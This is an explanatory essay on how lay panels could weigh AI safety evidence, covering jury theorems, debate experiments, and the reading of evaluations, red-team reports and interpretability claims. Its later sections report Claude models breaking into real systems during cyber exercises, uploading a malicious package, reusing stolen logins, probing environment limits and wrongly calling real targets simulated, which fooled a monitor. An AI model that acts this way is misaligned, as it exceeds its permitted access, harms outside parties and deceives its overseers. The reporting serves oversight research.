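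Members of real groups also differ in ability, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that adding much weaker members can lower a group's accuracy. For example, three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach a correct majority 90 percent of the time. Adding two more independent judges who are each right only 55 percent of the time lowers the group's accuracy to 85 percent.

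### When everyone makes the same mistake

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Secret ballots stop members from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can still be correlated because the voters have heard the same witnesses and learned the same concepts. A hot, noisy room can also make everyone's judgement worse.

Suppose a fifth of cases contain a misleading cue that fools every judge, such as an excellent score on a test whose answers the AI system had already seen. If each judge is right 75 percent of the time in the other cases, each is right 60 percent of the time overall. A panel of eleven will then be right 77 percent of the time, slightly more than if its members voted independently with the same 60 percent accuracy. A panel of 101 would be right 98 percent of the time with independent votes, but here it will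 be right only 80 percent of the time, and adding members cannot raise that figure.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this limit. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, which affects the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, so a large jury will almost certainly reach the ideal interpretation. But evidence can mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. As the jury grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

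The same limit applies to unanimous verdicts. Suppose half of the AI systems that come before a panel are safe, and the evidence favors the correct verdict 80 percent of the time. If every member votes "safe", the chance that the system really is safe can approach 80 percent but not exceed it. A panel that must be 95 percent sure could never approve a system on such evidence. Dietrich and List make the same point about a jury of ten million.

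Looking only at cases with the same kind of evidence, such as an impressive score from a badly designed test, might restore the independence of members' votes. But most members would probably be wrong in those cases, so a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. It rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible but considers it plausible that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

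Members can also make the same mistake because they follow the same person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* finds that a single very influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group is. On a panel about AI, that source could be the one member who works in software. Milder influence does less damage. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) describes earlier results in which majorities still beat individuals as long as the correlation between votes stays below a threshold.

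### What discussion can add

Counting votes ignores the reasons behind them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in the suspect's favour, so all three vote "guilty". If they talk first, they may discover that there are three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

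Members of a panel on AI would mostly hear the same testimony, but they would bring different knowledge to it. A nurse might know that worried patients rarely describe their symptoms in two minutes, and the others could rely on that knowledge. Discussion can also improve understanding of the evidence, as it did for mock jurors in a study of mitochondrial DNA evidence.

Panel members could also end up knowing different things if they divide up the reading. Suppose six members each read a sixth of a developer's 1,000 transcripts, and each finds one dangerous answer. Each might dismiss it as a rare slip, and they would learn that there were six only by discussing what they found.

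### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because no member alone can see the full case for the best option. In the classic experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. Other people had rated these qualities as good or bad, so A was the best candidate only according to their ratings.

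When every member read everything, 83 percent of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though the four members together had all the information and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they didn't.

Discussion mostly reinforced what members already thought. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had the most support before the discussion or was tied with one other candidate for the most. Seven groups chose A despite the divided information, and each had started with at least two members who preferred A. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which every member had read beforehand.

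A later meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, also found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided in this way. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and to spend more of that time on what everyone already knew. This is a serious problem because in Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), decision quality depended only on how much the group discussed facts that a single member had known beforehand.

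The nurse could therefore stay silent, or speak once and be forgotten while the others return to the developer's headline score. A fact also sounds more convincing when several people repeat it, even if they all got it from the same page.

Familiarity may help a group when evidence is divided among its members. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a murder mystery. Groups whose members knew each other did better when important clues were divided, but groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had all the evidence. Jurors usually start as strangers, while a citizens' panel that meets over several months, as the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board did, has more time to learn who knows what.

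### Debate before groups of judges

Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion in their October 2026 experiment on debate, which analysed the decisions of 507 people. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological topics, including quantum computers, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements about a topic and rated their confidence. One choice was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

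Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, in which each copy took three short turns. Others questioned an AI consultant instead. Everyone then chose again. Nobody had a hidden text to quote from, and participants were not allowed to look anything up.

Some participants went on to discuss the debate in an online chat room, either with one to three other people or with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. To study voting, the researchers did not bring anyone together. They sorted the separate answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the votes afterwards. In one version, more confident judges' votes counted for more. The results were:

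| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Majority of three separate votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three separate votes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
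| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only three of these improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: the gain for single judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, and the two gains for voting. The 11-point gain among people who later joined a discussion was not significant.

Debate corrected mistakes among single judges. Of the 92 people in that condition, 19 switched from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. Consultancy moved people about equally in both directions, yet the average confidence of its judges rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. But the debate judges started well below 50 percent accuracy, and their final 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing, because with only 92 people the true figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 68 percent.

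Accuracy rose by 19 points with voting, but the individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, so the larger figure overstates how much voting adds to debate. Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote is less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so voting exaggerated the change on both sides. The gap between 57.6 percent for single judges and 65.3 percent for weighted votes could also be due to chance. The gain from voting is about what the theorem predicts, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time should be right 65 percent of the time.

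Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident people are more often right, as they were in this experiment. After a debate, judges who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges in the same analysis. But in Liu and colleagues' study using detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so a panel shouldn't assume that weighting will help.

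Group discussion did not improve accuracy, although it raised average confidence from 66 to 71. About as many people switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is weak evidence against jury deliberation because the groups had only two to four members, who typed to each other for three to ten minutes. They had also all read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject, so they had little new information to share. The Cambridge board had far more time, and its members had different professional knowledge.

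Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges and found that discussion helped only mixed panels. Panels of seven that combined different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

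### How to set up a panel

These results are a reason to have members privately record their votes, confidence and reasons before they discuss the case. Organisers would then have judgements that discussion had not influenced, and could see whether discussion changed anyone's mind for a good reason. Announcing the early votes could be a mistake, because Stasser and Titus's groups rarely abandoned their initial favourite. A chair could instead begin by asking each member what they know or noticed that others might have missed.

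A panel could also appoint someone to argue against the emerging view. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see.

The voting rule depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each of eleven members has a 90 percent chance of voting to approve a safe AI system and a 40 percent chance of voting to approve a dangerous one. If their votes are independent, the panel's decisions will be:

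| Votes needed to approve | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | Over 99% | 25% |
| 8 of 11 | 98% | 3% |
| 11 of 11 | 31% | Under 0.01% |

Requiring eight of eleven votes prevents most dangerous approvals and blocks few safe systems, while requiring all eleven blocks most safe systems. In a real jury, members who disagree at first must keep talking until they agree, so a unanimous verdict doesn't represent eleven independent judgements. Unanimity can still protect the one member who knows something important, because the others can't outvote that person, but it also gives them a reason to keep pressing that person to give in.

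None of these rules protects a panel from a shared mistake. If a misleading test fools every member in a fifth of the dangerous cases, the panel will approve at least a fifth of the dangerous systems, even if approval must be unanimous. Choosing members with different backgrounds helps only if some of them would recognize that the test is misleading.

Better evidence can help more than a larger panel. If one team's tests give the wrong answer a fifth of the time, a panel that relies on them can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, whether it has 11 members or 101. If three teams are each that reliable and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be correct about 90 percent of the time.

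## What a panel can check in evaluations, red-team reports and interpretability claims

Whatever voting rule a panel uses, its members first have to work out how much the documents in front of them prove. Careful reading is enough for some of this. Anyone can find out how many trials a developer ran and who paid for them, provided the developer wrote it down. Other questions need an expert, and some have no answer yet:

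| | A lay reader can check | An expert has to judge | Experts can't yet say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How many trials there were, how many failed, who ran them and under what conditions | Whether the trials were independent and realistic, and how much each condition mattered | How often the system will fail in public use, and whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test |
| Red-team report | Who the testers were, who paid them, how long they had and what they found | Whether they had enough skill and access, and tried the right kinds of attack | How many failures nobody has found |
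| Interpretability claim | How often the pattern appeared, whether there was a comparison, and how sure the researchers are | Whether the comparison was fair, and whether changing the pattern changes the behaviour | Whether the pattern amounts to a belief or an intention, and what the tools have missed |

A panel can notice when a developer's argument depends on the answer to a question in the last column, even though it can't settle that question itself.

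### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a developer sends its medical chatbot 300 requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million such requests. This upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, comes from the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. The rule works because a chatbot that fails 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing every trial.

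A test of 300 trials usually catches a chatbot that fails often but can easily miss one that fails rarely. A chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time would pass all 300 trials in only about one of every 430 tests. One that fails once in every 1,000 uses would pass 74 percent of the time. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

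The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer wrote 30 questions and worded each one ten ways, and the chatbot responds the same way to all ten wordings, there were effectively only 30 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10 percent. A lay reader who sees the list of requests may well spot the repetition, but only an expert can say how similarly the chatbot responds to each wording.

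A report may omit earlier attempts. A chatbot that fails 0.5 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If the developer tests five versions with this failure rate, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one passes. The developer could then publish an accurate report on that version alone. No panel member could detect this by reading the report, but any of them could ask how many versions the developer tested.

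### What published results leave out

Developers often leave out basic information about their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the instructions given to the model. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and test.

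When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases. If a panel has only one team's score, a second team might therefore get a noticeably different one. The collection covers tests of all kinds, including mathematics and programming, so results for safety tests alone could agree more or less often.

The name of a test can be misleading. Reuel and colleagues cite a score of 99.4 percent "on MATH" that was actually for the advanced section of one version of that test. They have built a public tool that traces scores back in this way, with separate views for researchers and policy readers. But the dozen people they interviewed about it were evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, so the interviews don't show whether a juror could use it.

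### How conditions change a headline result

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an evaluation that is unusually open about its limits. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

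A lay reader can understand "12 out of 12". If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about how many other networks it could beat. A panel should also ask about the runs GPT-6 Astra did not finish, because leaving them out can overstate a model's success rate if it was struggling when they stopped.

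The conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. The test measured what the models can do, so a panel deciding whether to allow a public release would also need evidence about how easily users can get around the safeguards.

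Some other questions call for a test with the safeguards switched off. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case in which the developer claims that its model would not make conventional cyberattacks easier "even absent safeguards". Only a test without safeguards can support or refute that claim.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, though it did have automated protection software. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might have given a real team time to notice and stop the attack. A security expert could estimate how likely that is, but this test didn't measure it.

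A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that AISI had intended to block access. The headline that the models broke into a hardened network is true, but they did not have to get past all of its defences from the outside.

Zorz lists further differences between the test network and a typical company's. AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons, and the network was small and had no real users. In other ways, the test may have understated the danger, because better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human guiding them could have improved their results.

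When test conditions are easier than real ones, a model's failure is more informative, though a success is less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though it had no safeguards and nobody was trying to stop it, so it would probably also fail on its own against a similar network with active defenders. Lay readers can follow this reasoning once someone has explained which conditions made the test easier. Without that explanation, they might treat all of AISI's caveats as reasons to doubt the whole report.

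Panels should also be careful with the word "solved". When AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve an earlier and weaker network, it had succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could have been from about 7 to 65 percent.

### Whether the model treats a test as real

An AI system might behave better or worse when it recognises a test, though people who worry about systems gaming their tests usually expect better behaviour. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, in some cases while stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic then built simulated versions of these exercises to find out how its models tend to behave.

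Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside company's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when it was attacking a real company, so a panel can't treat it as a model that attacks only imaginary companies and may therefore be harmless in real use.

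Anthropic doesn't know how realistic the exercises were. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The comparison between models is more useful than any single rate, since all of them faced the same kind of tester. A panel could reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the two newer models, but not that the newer ones would attack a real company a third of the time, or that they never would.

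### What "nothing found" is worth

A red-team report that lists no failures may mean that the system is safe or that the testers didn't look hard enough. Effort is the easiest thing for a panel to check. If a flaw appears on average once in every 1,000 random attempts, a team that makes 1,000 attempts still has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Skilled testers do better because they don't try things at random, so the number of attempts is only a rough guide.

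More testing also doesn't help if the testers never try the right kind of situation. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the 2026 incidents. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within the systems the model was allowed to attack. Another month of the old tests would probably have found nothing more. A lay reader could have learned from a list which situations had been tested, but would hardly have thought to ask about this one.

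Anthropic also missed an incident when it searched its past transcripts. In July, it reported three incidents after using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company discovered this in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The July report was accurate about what the search had found, but a panel that took three as the total would have been wrong.

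The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result deserves more trust than the first, partly because the search was much wider and partly because it found all four known cases. But four cases are a small test of a search method, and finding them is little evidence of how well it would find a different kind of incident. A lay reader may also notice that the company used its own model to check its models for misbehaviour.

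Access and independence are fairly easy for a panel to check if the document describes them. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. This access lets METR find things that outsiders with an ordinary account can't. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, with any extension requiring both sides' agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs, but a panel should still ask whether METR wanted more time and got it.

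Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit task of finding flaws in the reasoning of the developer's safety case, as well as in the system, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own work. A list of these flaws, with the developer's replies, might be more useful to a lay panel than the safety case itself, since it would show which steps a competent person had doubted.

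### Reading Anthropic's account of the incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the four incidents is a good example of what a panel might have to read. The models were told in the exercises' instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

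Panel members could learn a lot just by comparing Anthropic's statements over time. The first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July with a note that it reflected the company's current understanding. In it, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic instead blamed the models' biased reasoning about the evidence that the targets were real and their recklessness in pursuing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

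The company deserves credit for correcting itself, but a panel that met in August would have seen only the more reassuring account. That is a reason for panels to ask how long a developer has had to investigate and whether anyone outside the company has reached the same conclusion.

Parts of the assessment are embarrassing to Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe. For example, the company now says it was a mistake to train the final version of Mythos 5 without some tasks that taught models to respect limits. It had left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy.

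Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But it also reports that Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment about 60 percent of the time in simulated programming and data tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The testers had made these tasks impossible to complete without testing the limits, so both statements can be true if real users rarely set such tasks. The company says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise. A careful juror could find this gap without technical training, by the same cross-checking that Shari Seidman Diamond saw in Tucson.

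Panels need an expert to judge other parts of the evidence. To test whether Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79 percent of the pieces did. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such information as real only 1 percent of the time. This looks like strong evidence that the model was ignoring signs it could have recognised that the system was real.

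But the comparison has a confound, the kind of flaw that mock jurors usually miss. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model addressed the issue only if it came up in its reasoning, which it didn't 27 percent of the time. This can't explain the whole difference, because the original model described the information as part of a simulation 72 percent of the time. An expert could tell a panel that the conclusion is probably still right, but that the gap between 79 and 1 percent overstates the difference.

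Panel members may also rely too heavily on the model's own explanations, which are in plain English and easy to follow. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. A panel could guard against this by reading what the model did before reading its explanation.

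### What an interpretability claim asserts

The weakest kind of interpretability claim is that a pattern of internal activity tends to appear alongside a behaviour. A stronger claim is that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A panel would most like to hear that a model has no hidden intention to cause harm. This is the hardest claim to support, because researchers would have to show that their tools would have found such an intention if it existed.

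Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate whether Mythos 5 internally recognized that its targets were real. One tool turns the model's internal activity into a paragraph of plain English. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Another tool looked for traces of words that express doubt, such as "perhaps". It found them at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

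Jurors who have heard of control groups could ask how often the tool would produce such descriptions if the model had no doubts. A reader can't tell, because the 19 percent has no comparison figure, although the 11.6 percent does. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up and calls the results inconclusive on their own.

The tool's descriptions are also much more vivid than the numbers. One said the model was building a "heads I win, tails I win" argument, which sounds like a confession. But signs of rationalising appeared consistently in only 103 of the 2,430 answers (4 percent) in which the model said its actions were harmless. Anthropic also points out an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the tool may simply have described that argument. A panel that remembers the quotation but forgets the 4 percent would be far more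 certain than the researchers are.

A comparison can also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic asked another of its models 300 times whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 answers the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task anyway. The tool found consistent signs of rationalising in ten of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the researchers compared the 210 answers only with the other 15, there was a 48 percent chance of finding no such signs in the 15 even if they were equally common in both groups. Most lay readers would need an expert to point this out.

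Researchers outside Anthropic have also disputed how much interpretability tools reveal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a popular method that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, which researchers then try to label. Patterns from untrained models with random settings were about as easy to label as those from trained models, so an intelligible label is not enough to show that a model has learned the concept. In the same year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that this method was worse than a much simpler one at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and gave work on it lower priority.

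Interpretability evidence can still be useful despite these two results. Google DeepMind's simpler method also reads a model's internal activity, and it worked well. A panel needs a comparison with a simpler method, or with a model that couldn't have the supposed property, and it can ask for one without understanding how the tool works. Some disagreements are about concepts and may be harder to resolve. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

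### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with explanations of human behaviour. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that restated the finding. For example, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned that brain scans showed activity in a relevant area, which added nothing to the explanation.

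People without training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant brain scans made little difference to the ratings of good explanations, which scored 0.86 without them and 0.90 with them, but raised the ratings of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. The scans therefore made people less sensitive to quality, cutting the gap between good and bad explanations by more than half. Students who had taken an introductory neuroscience course responded much as the untrained people did, while experts were not misled.

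*The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found a similar preference in several other sciences for explanations that include irrelevant detail about smaller parts or more basic processes. Interpretability researchers also explain behaviour by describing smaller parts, so this finding makes the comparison with AI more plausible. Lay judges might be more satisfied if a developer said that its chatbot is careful "because its caution circuits are active" than "because it avoids risks", although neither statement explains much.

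These experiments are only a partial guide to interpretability evidence because their neuroscience was irrelevant by design, whereas an interpretability result may be the best evidence available about whether a model is hiding something. Jurors who learned to ignore all such results would lose that evidence. Participants also rated how satisfying an explanation was, with no opposing expert and no decision to make. An opposing expert might remove much of the effect by asking them to judge the explanation without the sentence about the circuits, but the 2008 experiment didn't test this.

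### Evidence that shares a weakness

The developer often produces all three kinds of evidence. A panel would do better to find out which of the most important claims someone else has checked than to give less weight to everything the developer submits, which would be general scepticism. For example, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that the results of AISI's evaluation support that rating. A reassuring rating would need an outside check too, probably a stricter one, because a developer has more to gain from a reassuring rating.

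Several pieces of evidence may also share a weakness even if each is accurate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes how this could happen when AI models do much of the safety research. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and their human reviewers share biases too. Training a model to produce research that people approve of also removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In most sciences, later experiments would expose these errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

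How much shared errors matter depends on how the parts of the argument combine. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. Being 95 percent confident in the conclusion required being about 99.3 percent confident in each part. If a panel were 95 percent confident in each part, its confidence in all seven would be 70 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be 99.3 percent confident in claims about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more parts.

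These figures assume that the parts are independent. If the same mistake would make several parts false together, the chance that all seven are true is higher than 70 percent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. Shared mistakes are more dangerous when a developer offers several lines of evidence for a single claim, which Barrett and colleagues suggest as a way to raise confidence. The lines of evidence can all be wrong together if they share a false assumption, as three tests with the same unrealistic simulated patients would.

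In the Mythos 5 incident, three pieces of evidence all relied on the model's own account, which was wrong. The model wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. When researchers questioned it, it usually answered that its actions were having no effect on real systems. The monitor that read its reasoning also found little to worry about. A panel might count these as three independent sources.

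A panel can find overlaps like this one by asking each expert which single assumption would undermine the most evidence in the file if it were false, and whether anyone has tested that assumption.

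## Which ways of presenting evidence help

Panel members can ask good questions about an AI developer's file only if they understand it, which depends partly on how it is presented. Researchers have tested several ways to make technical evidence easier for lay people to understand. Most studies measured comprehension or satisfaction, and very few measured sensitivity. The table ranks the formats by the strength of the evidence that they help.

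| Format | What it improved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short video on what experts may properly claim | Sensitivity, in ratings of the expert but not in verdicts | Two experiments, one comparing good testimony with bad |
| Expert tutorial | Comprehension | One experiment with an untaught comparison group |
| Counts of cases | Comprehension, in some studies | Several experiments, mostly with short written cases |
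| Checklists and notebooks | Comprehension, slightly and only after deliberation | One realistic experiment with mixed results |
| One-page card about an AI system | Quality of written arguments, and satisfaction | One experiment with no right answers |
| Taking notes and questioning experts | Satisfaction only | The same experiment as for checklists |
| Plain-language view of AI test results | Satisfaction, among a few professionals | Interviews |
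| Safety case diagrams, neutral experts, opposing experts questioned together | Not established | Recommendations and indirect evidence |

### Teaching jurors what to look for

Researchers at Florida International University made a four-minute video for jurors, according to Criminal Legal News. It explains how forensic experts compare patterns such as fingerprints and shoe prints, and what US Department of Justice guidelines allow them to say about the results.

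LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, asked people to rate five pieces of testimony that broke the guidelines. Those who had watched an informational video about forensic science rated both the testimony and the expert lower. The video may have only made them more sceptical in general, which the study couldn't rule out because nobody rated testimony that followed the guidelines.

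In a second experiment, *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023), 641 participants watched a mock trial, and most of them heard an expert testify about a print. In one version the expert broke three of the guidelines (FIU News, *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*), and in another the expert followed them. People who had not seen the video rated the two experts about equally. Those who had seen it rated the expert who broke the guidelines about half a standard deviation less credible. If we picked one video-watcher from each version at random, the one who heard the proper testimony would give the higher credibility rating about 64 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no sensitivity to the difference.

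However, the video changed neither people's ratings of the print evidence nor their verdicts. That may be reasonable, since an expert can exaggerate a match that is real. But a panel that gives an overconfident tester a lower rating and then approves the system anyway has gained little. Special instructions after the trial had no effect.

A similar video about AI could teach panels that "no failures in 300 trials" does not mean "never fails". It would probably help them notice an expert who overclaims, but not one who describes a badly designed test in careful language. Somebody would first have to write rules for what AI experts may say, as the Department of Justice had already done for forensic experts.

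Longer teaching can improve comprehension substantially. In the Australian experiment *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, 470 people watched a simulated murder trial online. Most heard an expert spend 13 to 18 minutes explaining how laboratories produce a DNA profile and what a match means. On a knowledge quiz after the trial, people who had this tutorial averaged 63 percent, compared with 42 percent for those who did not. This 21-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the tutorial added than the rise in average scores from 24 percent before the trial to 59 percent after it, because the second quiz included ten new questions and people without the tutorial also scored 42 percent on it.

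People learned much more about how DNA testing works than about what a match proves, though the meaning of a match matters more for the verdict. Those who found the tutorial easy tended to learn slightly less, so organisers shouldn't rely on panel members to say whether they have understood.

The tutorial may also have made people more sceptical. Their average trust in DNA evidence fell from 6.5 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale, and the people who knew most afterwards were the least likely to convict. Since nobody heard evidence from a flawed DNA test, we can't tell whether people became better judges of DNA evidence or just trusted it less.

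### One failure rate, written two ways

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.02 percent of its conversations. If it has 100,000 conversations a day, that is about 20 dangerous conversations a day. Both statements describe the same failure rate, but the first sounds much safer.

Jonathan Koehler, who studied decision-making at the University of Texas, found that rewording a statistic can change what jurors believe. Some mock jurors heard that a suspect had a 0.1 percent chance of matching a blood sample by coincidence. Others heard that one person in 1,000 would match by coincidence. Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal* (1998) reports that the two versions differed by a single sentence. According to Times Higher Education, 56 percent of jurors who heard the percentage thought the suspect was 99 percent likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10 percent of those who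 heard "one person in 1,000".

One explanation, which *The Innocent v The Fickle Few* calls exemplar-cueing theory, is that people give more weight to a possibility when they can easily think of examples. "One in 1,000" makes them imagine the other people who would match, so the DNA evidence seems weaker. For a chatbot, a count makes them imagine the patients who would be harmed, so the danger seems greater. A developer would therefore prefer the percentage and its critics the count.

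Koehler's result shows that the format changes how persuasive a number is. It doesn't show which format leads to better judgements, because the right conclusion about the defendant also depends on the other evidence. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, a 2003 experiment, gives a stronger reason to use counts, because people estimated probabilities more accurately when they saw how many true and false matches to expect.

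An automated monitor for dangerous chatbot conversations shows why it helps to present evidence as counts rather than percentages alone. Suppose the monitor flags 90 percent of dangerous conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones, and that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are dangerous. It will flag 90 of the dangerous conversations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, or about 8 percent, are dangerous. Many people given only the monitor's 90 and 1 percent rates would conclude that a flagged conversation is almost certainly dangerous.

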